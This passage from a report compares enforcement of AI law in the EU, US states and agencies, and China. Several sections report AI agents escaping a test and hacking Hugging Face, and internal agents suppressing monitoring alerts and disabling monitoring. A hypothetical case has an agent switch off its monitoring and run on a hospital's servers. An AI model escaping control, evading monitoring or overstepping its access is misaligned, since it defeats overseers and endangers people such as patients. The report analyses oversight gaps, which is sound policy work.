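A member state also needs a notifying authority. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that this authority decides which outside organisations may assess high-risk systems before sale, but does not assess AI itself. The organisations are mostly testing and certification firms, and they must be independent of the companies whose systems they assess. Once the authority has approved a firm and notified the Commission and the other member states, the firm is called a notified body.

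Most high-risk systems never go to a notified body. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how countries apply the Act, says outside assessment covers some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amending law, is meant to spare notified bodies repeated paperwork. Under the text in the Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a body that certifies both lifts and medical devices has to apply only once to assess the AI in them.

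Member states must also name the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen. These bodies can obtain the documents that companies must keep under the Act, but the Act gives them no power to impose fines.

### Three tiers of fines

Article 99 of the Act sets maximum fines for AI systems, and each country writes its own penalty rules below them:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
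|---|---|
| Selling or using a prohibited system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Breaking the duties for high-risk systems or the transparency rules | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving an authority or notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. The Omnibus also gave "tailored penalty caps", as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls them, to firms slightly larger than that, with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

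Under the rule for small firms, a company with 100 employees and a turnover of €40 million could be fined at most €1.2 million for breaking the high-risk rules, compared with €15 million under the rules for models.

The lowest tier of fines is less sensible because it gives a company that expects a 3% fine some reason to send misleading test results and risk a further 1%. The single maximum for model providers does not create this incentive.

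### Spain's dedicated agency

Spain set up its Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) in 2023, before the Act became law. IAPP's *AESIA's AI guidelines* credits Spain with the first dedicated national AI authority in the EU. AESIA is an autonomous agency under the digital ministry, based in A Coruña. It reported having around 30 staff in August 2025 (AESIA, 2025), about a fifth of what the European AI Office had a year later.

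AESIA's first substantial work was a regulatory sandbox for high-risk systems. The agency used the results to write 16 guidelines on complying with the Act, which it published in February 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The guidelines gave companies practical advice while the EU's technical standards were still unfinished.

Three years after creating AESIA, Spain had still not given the agency a full legal basis or settled the national penalties it would apply. In May 2026 the government approved a draft law that classes breaches as minor, serious or very serious. Management Solutions' *Draft Organic Law on the Responsible Use and Governance of AI* reports that the deadline for amendments passed on 30 June, with final approval still to come. Under the draft, AESIA would share supervision of AI in employment, biometrics and education with the data protection agency and the judiciary's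 governing council, according to DLA Piper's *Spain government approves the draft organic law* (2026).

### Germany's network regulator

Germany assigned supervision under the AI Act to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecommunications, energy, post and railways. The agency employs roughly 3,000 people but did not specify in its announcement of the new role how many work on AI. The German law took effect on 29 July 2026, and the agency now supervises areas including AI used in worker management, education and critical infrastructure (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It is also the central contact point for complaints and forwards those that other bodies should handle.

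The agency was already running an AI Service Desk, which helps small companies work out which risk level their systems fall under in the Act. It is now setting up a sandbox and a centre of experts to help other German authorities with difficult decisions.

Germany divides oversight of AI among quite a few authorities. The financial supervisor and the media regulators of the federal states remain responsible for their own fields, and the states can choose whether to transfer their powers over AI to the Bundesnetzagentur. Germany therefore has to align these authorities with one another before it can align with those of other countries. An amendment from the Bundestag (2026), the German parliament, provides for a committee of federal and state authorities to coordinate them.

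### Ireland's fifteen authorities

Ireland designated 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities in 2025 and added an office to coordinate them a year later. The president signed the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act on 21 July 2026. Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) notes that parliament passed the Act quickly and without amendment.

The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) describes the new office as an independent statutory body. The office is the contact point for the public and the Commission, supports joint investigations and gives the 15 authorities access to technical experts. The authorities handle enforcement, starting with notices. They can then prohibit or seize a product, and finally seek fines or prosecute. Independent adjudicators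 and courts act as a check on these powers.

The department expected the office to be working by 2 August. The office's first chief executive, Paul Byrne, came from the Medical Council, which regulates Irish doctors. The department gave no staff numbers. It promised further legislation in the autumn to take account of the Omnibus.

AESIA can concentrate on AI, but it is small and has little enforcement experience. The Bundesnetzagentur has experienced inspectors and lawyers, but its leaders must divide their attention between AI and other responsibilities such as electricity grids. Ireland's authorities know their fields, but few could afford their own AI engineers, so much depends on how many the central office can hire. Germany is probably best placed to handle a difficult case soon because it has the largest established regulator.

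### Most countries missed the deadline

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most were behind schedule one week before the deadline. By March 2026, only eight countries were on the Commission's list of national contact points, according to Marcelin.

The Future of Life Institute counted again on 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, and found that nine countries had designated both kinds of authority. Twelve had a proposal, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six, including Austria and Belgium, had none of these. Germany, one of the twelve, passed its law the following month. All 27 countries had named their fundamental rights bodies, which was easier because those bodies already existed and needed few new powers.

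A country that counts as finished may still have gaps. Denmark was among the nine because of a 2025 law, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that the country had no authority for the new transparency rules. The government's bill had lapsed when Denmark held an election in March. Danish companies still had to follow the rules, but Johan Busse, who chairs the country's Data Ethics Council, objected that someone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

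The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a country that misses a deadline, and the case may end in the EU's Court of Justice. But this process is slow, and a court ruling does not provide trained inspectors.

### High-risk duties wait until 2027 and 2028

The late countries gained some time because the EU postponed the Act's most demanding rules for AI systems. The rules for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, were to apply from 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The final law fixes both dates, whether or not the technical standards are ready.

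Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, records that the European Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June by 423 votes to 57. The Omnibus entered into force only six days before the first duties would have started.

The delay makes practical sense because, without standards, each provider would have had to decide for itself what counts as good enough training data, for example, and authorities in different countries would probably have given different answers. The exemption for older systems is harder to defend. Orrick explains that a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if the provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company with a weak hiring tool therefore has good reason to launch it shortly before the December 2027 date and change it as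 little as possible.

Until then, national authorities can enforce two main sets of rules. The first bans certain practices, most of them since February 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* names nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The newest ban, on AI that makes fake intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

The second set, the transparency rules, took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, chatbots must identify themselves as AI, deepfakes must be labelled, and AI-generated content must carry marks that software can detect. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks.

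The Act currently leaves a large gap in hiring. National authorities can use it against software that claims to read applicants' emotions in video interviews, because the Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace, but they can't yet use it against software that ranks women's CVs lower than men's. The best options against such ranking software are discrimination law and data protection law.

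### A CV-screening tool in three countries

A company in Dublin develops software that ranks job applications and sells it to employers in Ireland, Germany and Spain. The software launches in January 2028, so the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply in full.

A company selling hiring software first does the conformity assessment itself, and no notified body or public authority has to test the tool before it goes on sale. The company must show, among other things, that it has looked for risks, used suitable training data, kept proper records and made it possible for a person to overrule the ranking. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

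The tool runs on another company's general-purpose model. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing what information and technical access the Dublin firm will get.

Some of its customers have duties too. Before using the tool, a city council must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights and send the result to the market surveillance authority. Uuk reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to do the assessment.

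For example, a retailer in Cologne might use an AI tool to assess job applicants and reject a woman who suspects that the tool marked her down for two years of parental leave. The retailer has to tell her that it used the tool, and she can ask it to explain what part the tool played. She can also complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, which must take her complaint into account but doesn't have to investigate every complaint and can't award her compensation or the job. In Ireland, she might first need the central office's help to find the right authority among the country's 15.

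The agency asks the Dublin company for its test results and training data. It can get the source code too, but only if the documents and its own tests haven't settled the question. The agency finds that the tool ranks people with career breaks lower even when their qualifications are the same. Most of these people are women, so the agency also has to involve Germany's fundamental rights bodies.

Under Article 79, the agency then orders the company to fix the tool or take it off the market, and sets a deadline of no more than 15 working days. The company must make the correction everywhere in the EU where it sells the tool, so if it cooperates, applicants in Madrid and Dublin also benefit from the German investigation.

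If the company refuses, the agency can provisionally ban the tool in Germany and notify the Commission and the other EU countries, which have three months to object. If none of them objects, the other countries must all restrict the tool as well.

But AESIA might object, perhaps because it has tested the Spanish version on Spanish CVs and found no bias. The Commission then has six months from the German notification to decide whether the ban was justified. Until it decides, the tool can stay on sale in Spain while banned in Germany. If the ban was justified, every country must take the tool off the market; otherwise, Germany must lift the ban.

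The agency can also fine the company, up to the maximum for the 3% tier. Authorities in Spain and Ireland could fine it for the same fault, but each must take into account any fines the others have already imposed.

### Can 27 countries apply one law alike?

The example suggests that a ban will spread fairly reliably. The company can't escape the German agency by having its headquarters in Dublin, and Ireland can't hold up the case by doing nothing. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, the authority in a company's home country normally leads cross-border cases and can delay them.

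However, an authority's inaction doesn't trigger any procedure. If the woman had lived in a country whose authority had three staff, or none, her complaint might have gone no further, and the Commission would have had no national decision to review. Strict authorities can therefore correct lenient ones only on products also sold in their own countries. Oversight of a hiring tool sold only in Estonia depends entirely on Estonia, which was one of the six countries without an authority in June.

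Fines are likely to vary more than bans, because Article 99 sets maximums but no minimums. Two authorities could agree on what is wrong with the tool and still impose very different fines. Marcelin cites researchers who expect uneven enforcement because so much of it still falls to national authorities.

The AI Board is mainly responsible for aligning the authorities. The European Commission lists ten board meetings between September 2024 and November 2026. Article 65 of the Act, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, also requires two standing groups in which market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities can compare their work. At the November meeting, according to Uuk, countries shared their experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices. They also agreed that the board would elect a chair for two years. A member state had chaired it until then, and the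 longer term should make it easier to complete work.

The board can only advise. It can't overrule the Bundesnetzagentur or order AESIA to open a case, and the Commission decides the dispute over the hiring tool. The board can be more useful before a dispute begins. One of its groups has worked with medical device regulators on answers to common questions about how the AI Act fits with medical device law. Similar advice on hiring software could say which groups of applicants to compare and how large a difference in ranking should worry an authority. With that advice, AESIA and the Bundesnetzagentur could at least have run the same test on the Dublin company's tool.

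## United States oversight by states, agencies and voluntary accord

Congress has not passed a law like the EU's AI Act, and no federal body has the European AI Office's powers over developers. CAISI, the American testing institute, works by voluntary agreement with developers. President Trump set up a scheme by executive order in June 2026 that, Newsday reports, lets federal officials vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release if the developer chooses to take part.

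The states have written the binding rules for frontier developers. California matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

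The Act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A model must be able to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The Act does not cover a hiring tool that rates women lower, however many women it affects.

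Every large developer must publish a safety framework, its own plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. The required contents include independent assessments, internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and incident response, according to Brookings. The developer must review the framework every year. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must also publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

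Under SB 53, a company decides what commitments to make in its framework and must then keep them. If the framework commits the company to testing whether each model can help with biological weapons, skipping the test is a violation. A company that makes fewer commitments therefore has fewer that can be enforced against it.

Under this approach, companies design and disclose their safety practices, and public bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. So far, the checking is the weaker part. SB 53 does not give Californian officials the power to demand a model's weights and run tests on it, as the European Commission can. The report concludes that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

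Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to wildfires and earthquakes. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority that can deal with it, such as the police. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the report to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model.

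Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in using their own models internally, according to the bill text posted by the law firm Sidley. Neither these summaries nor the incident reports are open to public records requests. But the office can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains.

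Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and has to sue to do so. A court can then impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The EU's maximum for a company of that size is about 1,500 times higher.

### A hack below the reporting threshold

SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. California decided that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

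The definition of a critical safety incident makes this easier to understand. It has four categories:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

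The hack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The last category doesn't require injury, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, and whether catastrophic risk increased is debatable. A developer can therefore lose control of hundreds of agents without having to report anything.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake by choosing it over a broader bill, according to Pho. Newsom vetoed that bill, Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted autonomously in a way no user had asked for and this demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

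The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found a different possible breach. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's allegation that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not published them for its Astra models. This would be a good first test of the rule that companies must follow their own frameworks, because a court could compare OpenAI's commitment with what it published. By early December, no lawsuit under SB 53 had become public.

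### California sues under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack on 16 November 2026. His claims rest on the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which lets the state act against conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares.

His investigation had started only in September, with a subpoena at the end of that month. It produced facts that SB 53 had not. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, 27 of which it had disclosed publicly.

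Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive, given what it knew about its models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the hack.

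The complaint mentions the discovery, which OpenAI reported in early October, that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This comes closer to SB 53's last category than the hack did. If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply, but Bonta would still have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

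The older laws also allow larger penalties. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it found one violation for each of a million misled Californians, each defendant could owe up to $2.5 billion. Bonta is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and for an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices.

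Public nuisance is the riskier claim. A California appeals court accepted it against makers of lead paint in 2017, but an Orange County judge rejected a similar case against opioid manufacturers in 2021. OpenAI can argue that a hack of one company did not interfere with a right of the general public. Bonta will presumably answer that nuisance law lets a court act before a danger has caused its full harm.

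Other states are using existing powers too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that demanded answers about the same breach.

### New York's RAISE Act and its new office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the state's version of SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature narrow it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

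New York's requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports are now identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The two states also define catastrophic risk identically, and their definitions of a critical safety incident are the same in substance. A second Hugging Face hack could fall below New York's threshold for the same reasons.

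The amendments also removed the strongest part of the original bill, a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, a shorter deadline than California's 15 days from discovery.

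New York's RAISE Act also creates an office to enforce the law, which California did not do. The office is in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the office reports to the head of that department and can adopt regulations to carry out the Act. Large developers must file a statement with the office identifying the business, and must pay $1,000 for each day they fail to do so. There is one channel for incident reports from developers and the public, and another for companies' assessments of the risks from internal use.

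The power of New York's office to make regulations could matter more than the penalties. An incident report in California can be a few sentences long. New York's office could require more detail, or explain what counts as a material increase in risk, without new legislation. It can't rewrite the definition, though, and a court could strike down a rule that went beyond the Act.

The office shares enforcement with New York's attorney general. It can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. This would spare companies from reporting the same incident twice if the federal government required a report.

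The office sits within a financial regulator that already knows how to examine large companies reluctant to disclose information. Since 2017, the department has required banks and insurers to report cyberattacks within 72 hours. It has no comparable experience with frontier models, so it will have to recruit specialists. According to the Carnegie report, Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

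### The White House Accord

The federal government's main response to the incidents of 2026 is a one-page set of promises called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

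Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the companies promise "four layers of controls and auditing". Outside evaluators are to check each company's work, and independent board members are to oversee it. The accord also mentions future "laws or regulations". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start".

It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each of them agreed to do:

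| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | A safety team of its own, an outside auditor under contract, and a public timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for those controls and, if possible, a compliance review by independent board members |

These commitments are modest. A company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract on December 31, because the commitments set no date for the auditor to finish. The board meeting is only an aim. Each company writes its own minimum standards, so two companies could both comply while accepting very different risks.

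Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. The government therefore cannot use it to fine a company or take one to court for missing a date. The White House could still embarrass the company or treat it less favourably. That threat is real because the administration was deciding in July which organisations could use new models, but it depends on the president's mood and how much he wants the company's help.

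A developer that breaks a promise could still face legal action under other laws. If it includes outside audits in its SB 53 framework and then skips them, California can sue. If it tells customers that an independent auditor has checked its model when none has, it may be deceiving them, and the Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive business practices.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can reach

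The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law across most of the American economy. Its basic statute, which dates from 1914, bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce but does not mention AI.

The FTC began examining AI developers in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and people at other AI companies. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, describes the federal and Californian inquiries as part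 of the same increase in official scrutiny. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their decisions. Suppose a developer advertises that it tests its agents in sealed environments, while its engineers know that agents keep getting out. A hospital that bought the product because of that claim would have a strong complaint. The FTC would have to prove that the claim was misleading and mattered to the decision to buy, but not that an agent had harmed the hospital.

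The FTC can find a practice unfair even if the company made no false statement. It has to show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC apply this test to a hotel chain whose weak security had exposed guests' card details. If an escaped AI agent stole patients' records, the patients would be in much the same position as the hotel guests. They would not have chosen the developer and could not have protected themselves.

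The law is much less useful against a danger that has not yet affected consumers. A company could train a model that is very good at designing pathogens without releasing it or saying anything false about it. The FTC might argue that injury was likely, but it would be asking a judge to predict a catastrophe from test results. It also has no authority to set a general limit on how capable or risky a model may be. Courts also expect its orders to be specific. In 2018 an appeal court threw out an order for a medical laboratory to run a reasonable security programme, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do.

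The FTC normally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead it obtains an order, usually through a settlement, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. But some of its orders are more severe than a fine. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the face recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. An order to delete a frontier model would be a much bigger step, and the developer would fight it for years.

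The FTC's investigation also has close ties to the White House. Trump removed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Andrew Ferguson, whom he made FTC chairman that January, is now a vice chair of the task force that agreed the accord's deadlines. If a company breaks one of the accord's promises, its relations with the administration may influence whether the FTC acts.

### The fight over federal override

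Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all, which lawyers call preemption. A president cannot do this alone, because an executive order does not repeal a state statute.

Congress came close to overriding state AI laws in 2025. The House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders then tried to add an override to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general objected that states needed to be free to protect their residents, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The final bill left out the override.

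The administration looked for ways to override state AI laws without Congress. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, asked whether it had the power to do so. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed the inquiry in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Such lawsuits can challenge only one statute at a time, unlike an act of Congress, which could override all the state laws at once.

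On 20 March 2026 the White House proposed a legislative framework that would override state AI laws, protect children and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California who favours a national standard, has circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The text on his office's website shares some concepts with SB 53, such as catastrophic risk and corporate affiliates.

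A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025 goes in the opposite direction. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing them. A company that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

Anthropic has drafted its own AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026 while the company was still circulating it confidentially in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic later conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough"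 and promised to rewrite it.

Companies have a reasonable case for one national law. A model is the same in California and New York, and federal agencies know far more than states about weapons and foreign hackers. Fifty reporting systems with different deadlines would also take up engineers' time during an emergency.

But this argument is weakest for the laws on frontier models. New York deliberately copied California's requirements, and both states can accept federal reporting rules in place of their own, though Congress has not written any. Supporters of the state laws could accept an override that set an equally strong federal standard or let states go further. They fear a law that removes SB 53 and leaves only the voluntary accord.

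The exact wording could also affect Bonta's lawsuit. A clause that overrides state laws "regulating AI models" might not affect it, because the suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which applies to every kind of business. A broader clause covering any state action over AI safety could end the lawsuit, which is the only one so far that a state has brought against a developer over an escaped agent.

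None of the proposals is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. Democrats, who won both houses in November, will then decide which ones to revive, though Trump can veto what they pass.

### An escaped agent in San Francisco

Suppose that on Monday 1 February 2027, engineers at a large developer in San Francisco discover that one of their agents is missing from its logs. The company uses the agent to manage its own computers and has not released it. The agent switched off its monitoring and has been running since Saturday on the servers of a hospital in Buffalo, New York. The servers are now so slow that nurses can't open some patients' drug records.

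Patients could be given the wrong drug, so the risk of death or serious injury is imminent. The company has until Tuesday to tell an authority that can deal with the danger. Neither state's Act requires it to call the hospital, although any sensible company would do that first.

If a patient has already been hurt, the case is clearly a critical safety incident. If the company reaches that conclusion on the day of the discovery, it must notify New York's office by Thursday. It has until Tuesday 16 February to notify California's Office of Emergency Services.

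If nobody has been hurt, the company has more room to argue that it need not report the incident. The agent did subvert its monitoring outside a test, but the company may decide that this did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The company initially makes that judgement itself, and if it decides not to report, officials may learn about the incident from the hospital or a journalist.

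| Public body | When the developer must tell it | What it can do about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Police or another public safety agency | Within 24 hours, if death or serious injury is imminent | Investigate and help the hospital |
| New York's AI office | Within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has happened | Seek penalties for breaches of the Act |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery | Pass the report to other officials |
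| California's attorney general | No separate duty | Ask a state court to order a halt |
| FTC | No general duty | Ask a federal court to order a halt |
| The White House and CAISI | No duty | Ask the company to stop |

No official in the table can order a halt on their own authority. Bonta's office could ask a judge in San Francisco for a temporary restraining order, which courts sometimes grant within a day. His lawyers would need evidence, most of it on the company's computers, that the company was probably breaking the law and that waiting would do serious harm. They would also have to know about the agent, which the company has no duty to report to them.

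The FTC could make a similar request to a federal judge, but it would have to connect the incident to an unfair or deceptive practice, which would be easier if the company had advertised its monitoring as reliable. The president could call the chief executive and would probably get a quick answer.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. If a company discovered such an attack in its first hour and took the full 72 hours to report it to New York, the attack would be over before the report was filed. Even a court order to the developer would not by itself stop a copy of the agent on someone else's machines. The hospital's own technicians are best placed to stop it on Monday, because they can disconnect the servers as soon as someone tells them what is running there.

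## Oversight in China, South Korea, Japan and Singapore

Chinese officials can suspend a public chatbot without going to court, whereas no American official in the Buffalo example could have stopped the agent that way. The provider must also file the chatbot with Chinese officials before launch. South Korea's science ministry has so far hardly enforced the country's broad AI statute. Japan's AI statute contains no penalties. Singapore has no general AI law and gives companies free software to test their own systems.

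### How a chatbot gets its number in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the Chinese internet, including what people may publish there. Its *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), which six other government bodies also signed, cover services that generate text, pictures, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They don't cover models that companies and laboratories use only internally, so a Chinese developer can train a very capable model and use it in-house without filing anything under these rules.

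The duty to file applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". This sounds narrow, but ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that it generally takes in every public chatbot and image generator. The process has four steps:

1. The company files its algorithm with the national CAC. The law firm survey by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, lists this duty in rules from 2022 on recommendation algorithms. ChinaTalk calls it largely a formality.
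2. The company tests its training data, its model and its safeguards, using a national standard as the guide.
3. It submits a second filing, for generative AI, to the CAC's provincial office, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain. Officials then test the model themselves, usually more than once.
4. When the filing is complete, the CAC adds the service to a public list. The company has to show the model's name and filing number in the product.

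In February 2026, officials in Beijing said filing there took two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). They attributed the shorter time to one-to-one guidance for applicants.

An app that runs on another company's filed model needs only a registration with the local cyberspace office, a shorter procedure. The CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) counts 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps up to 31 October 2026. Ten months earlier the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Registrations have more than doubled since then and grown faster than filings, so a growing share of Chinese AI products reach the public without a full filing of their own.

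### What the company has to test

The national standard has supported the filing process since November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would have trouble showing officials that its service was ready. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft it. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets these minimums, among others:

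| What the company checks | Size of the check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | A bank of 2,000 questions | 90% acceptable |

An answer fails if it contains any of 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from inciting subversion to promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial (such as infringing copyright), and seven concern other people's rights, including their health and privacy. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. Telling a man on warfarin to take ibuprofen would probably count as a failure, so on this point China requires more of a general chatbot before launch than Britain or the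 EU does.

However, the 90% is an average across all the risks. The question bank needs only 20 questions on endangering someone's health, so a chatbot could get all of them wrong and still pass.

The company also needs 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Without the second set, a developer could pass by building a chatbot that refused every sensitive question. The 2024 document on which the standard builds required a model to refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second.

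### Inspections and penalties

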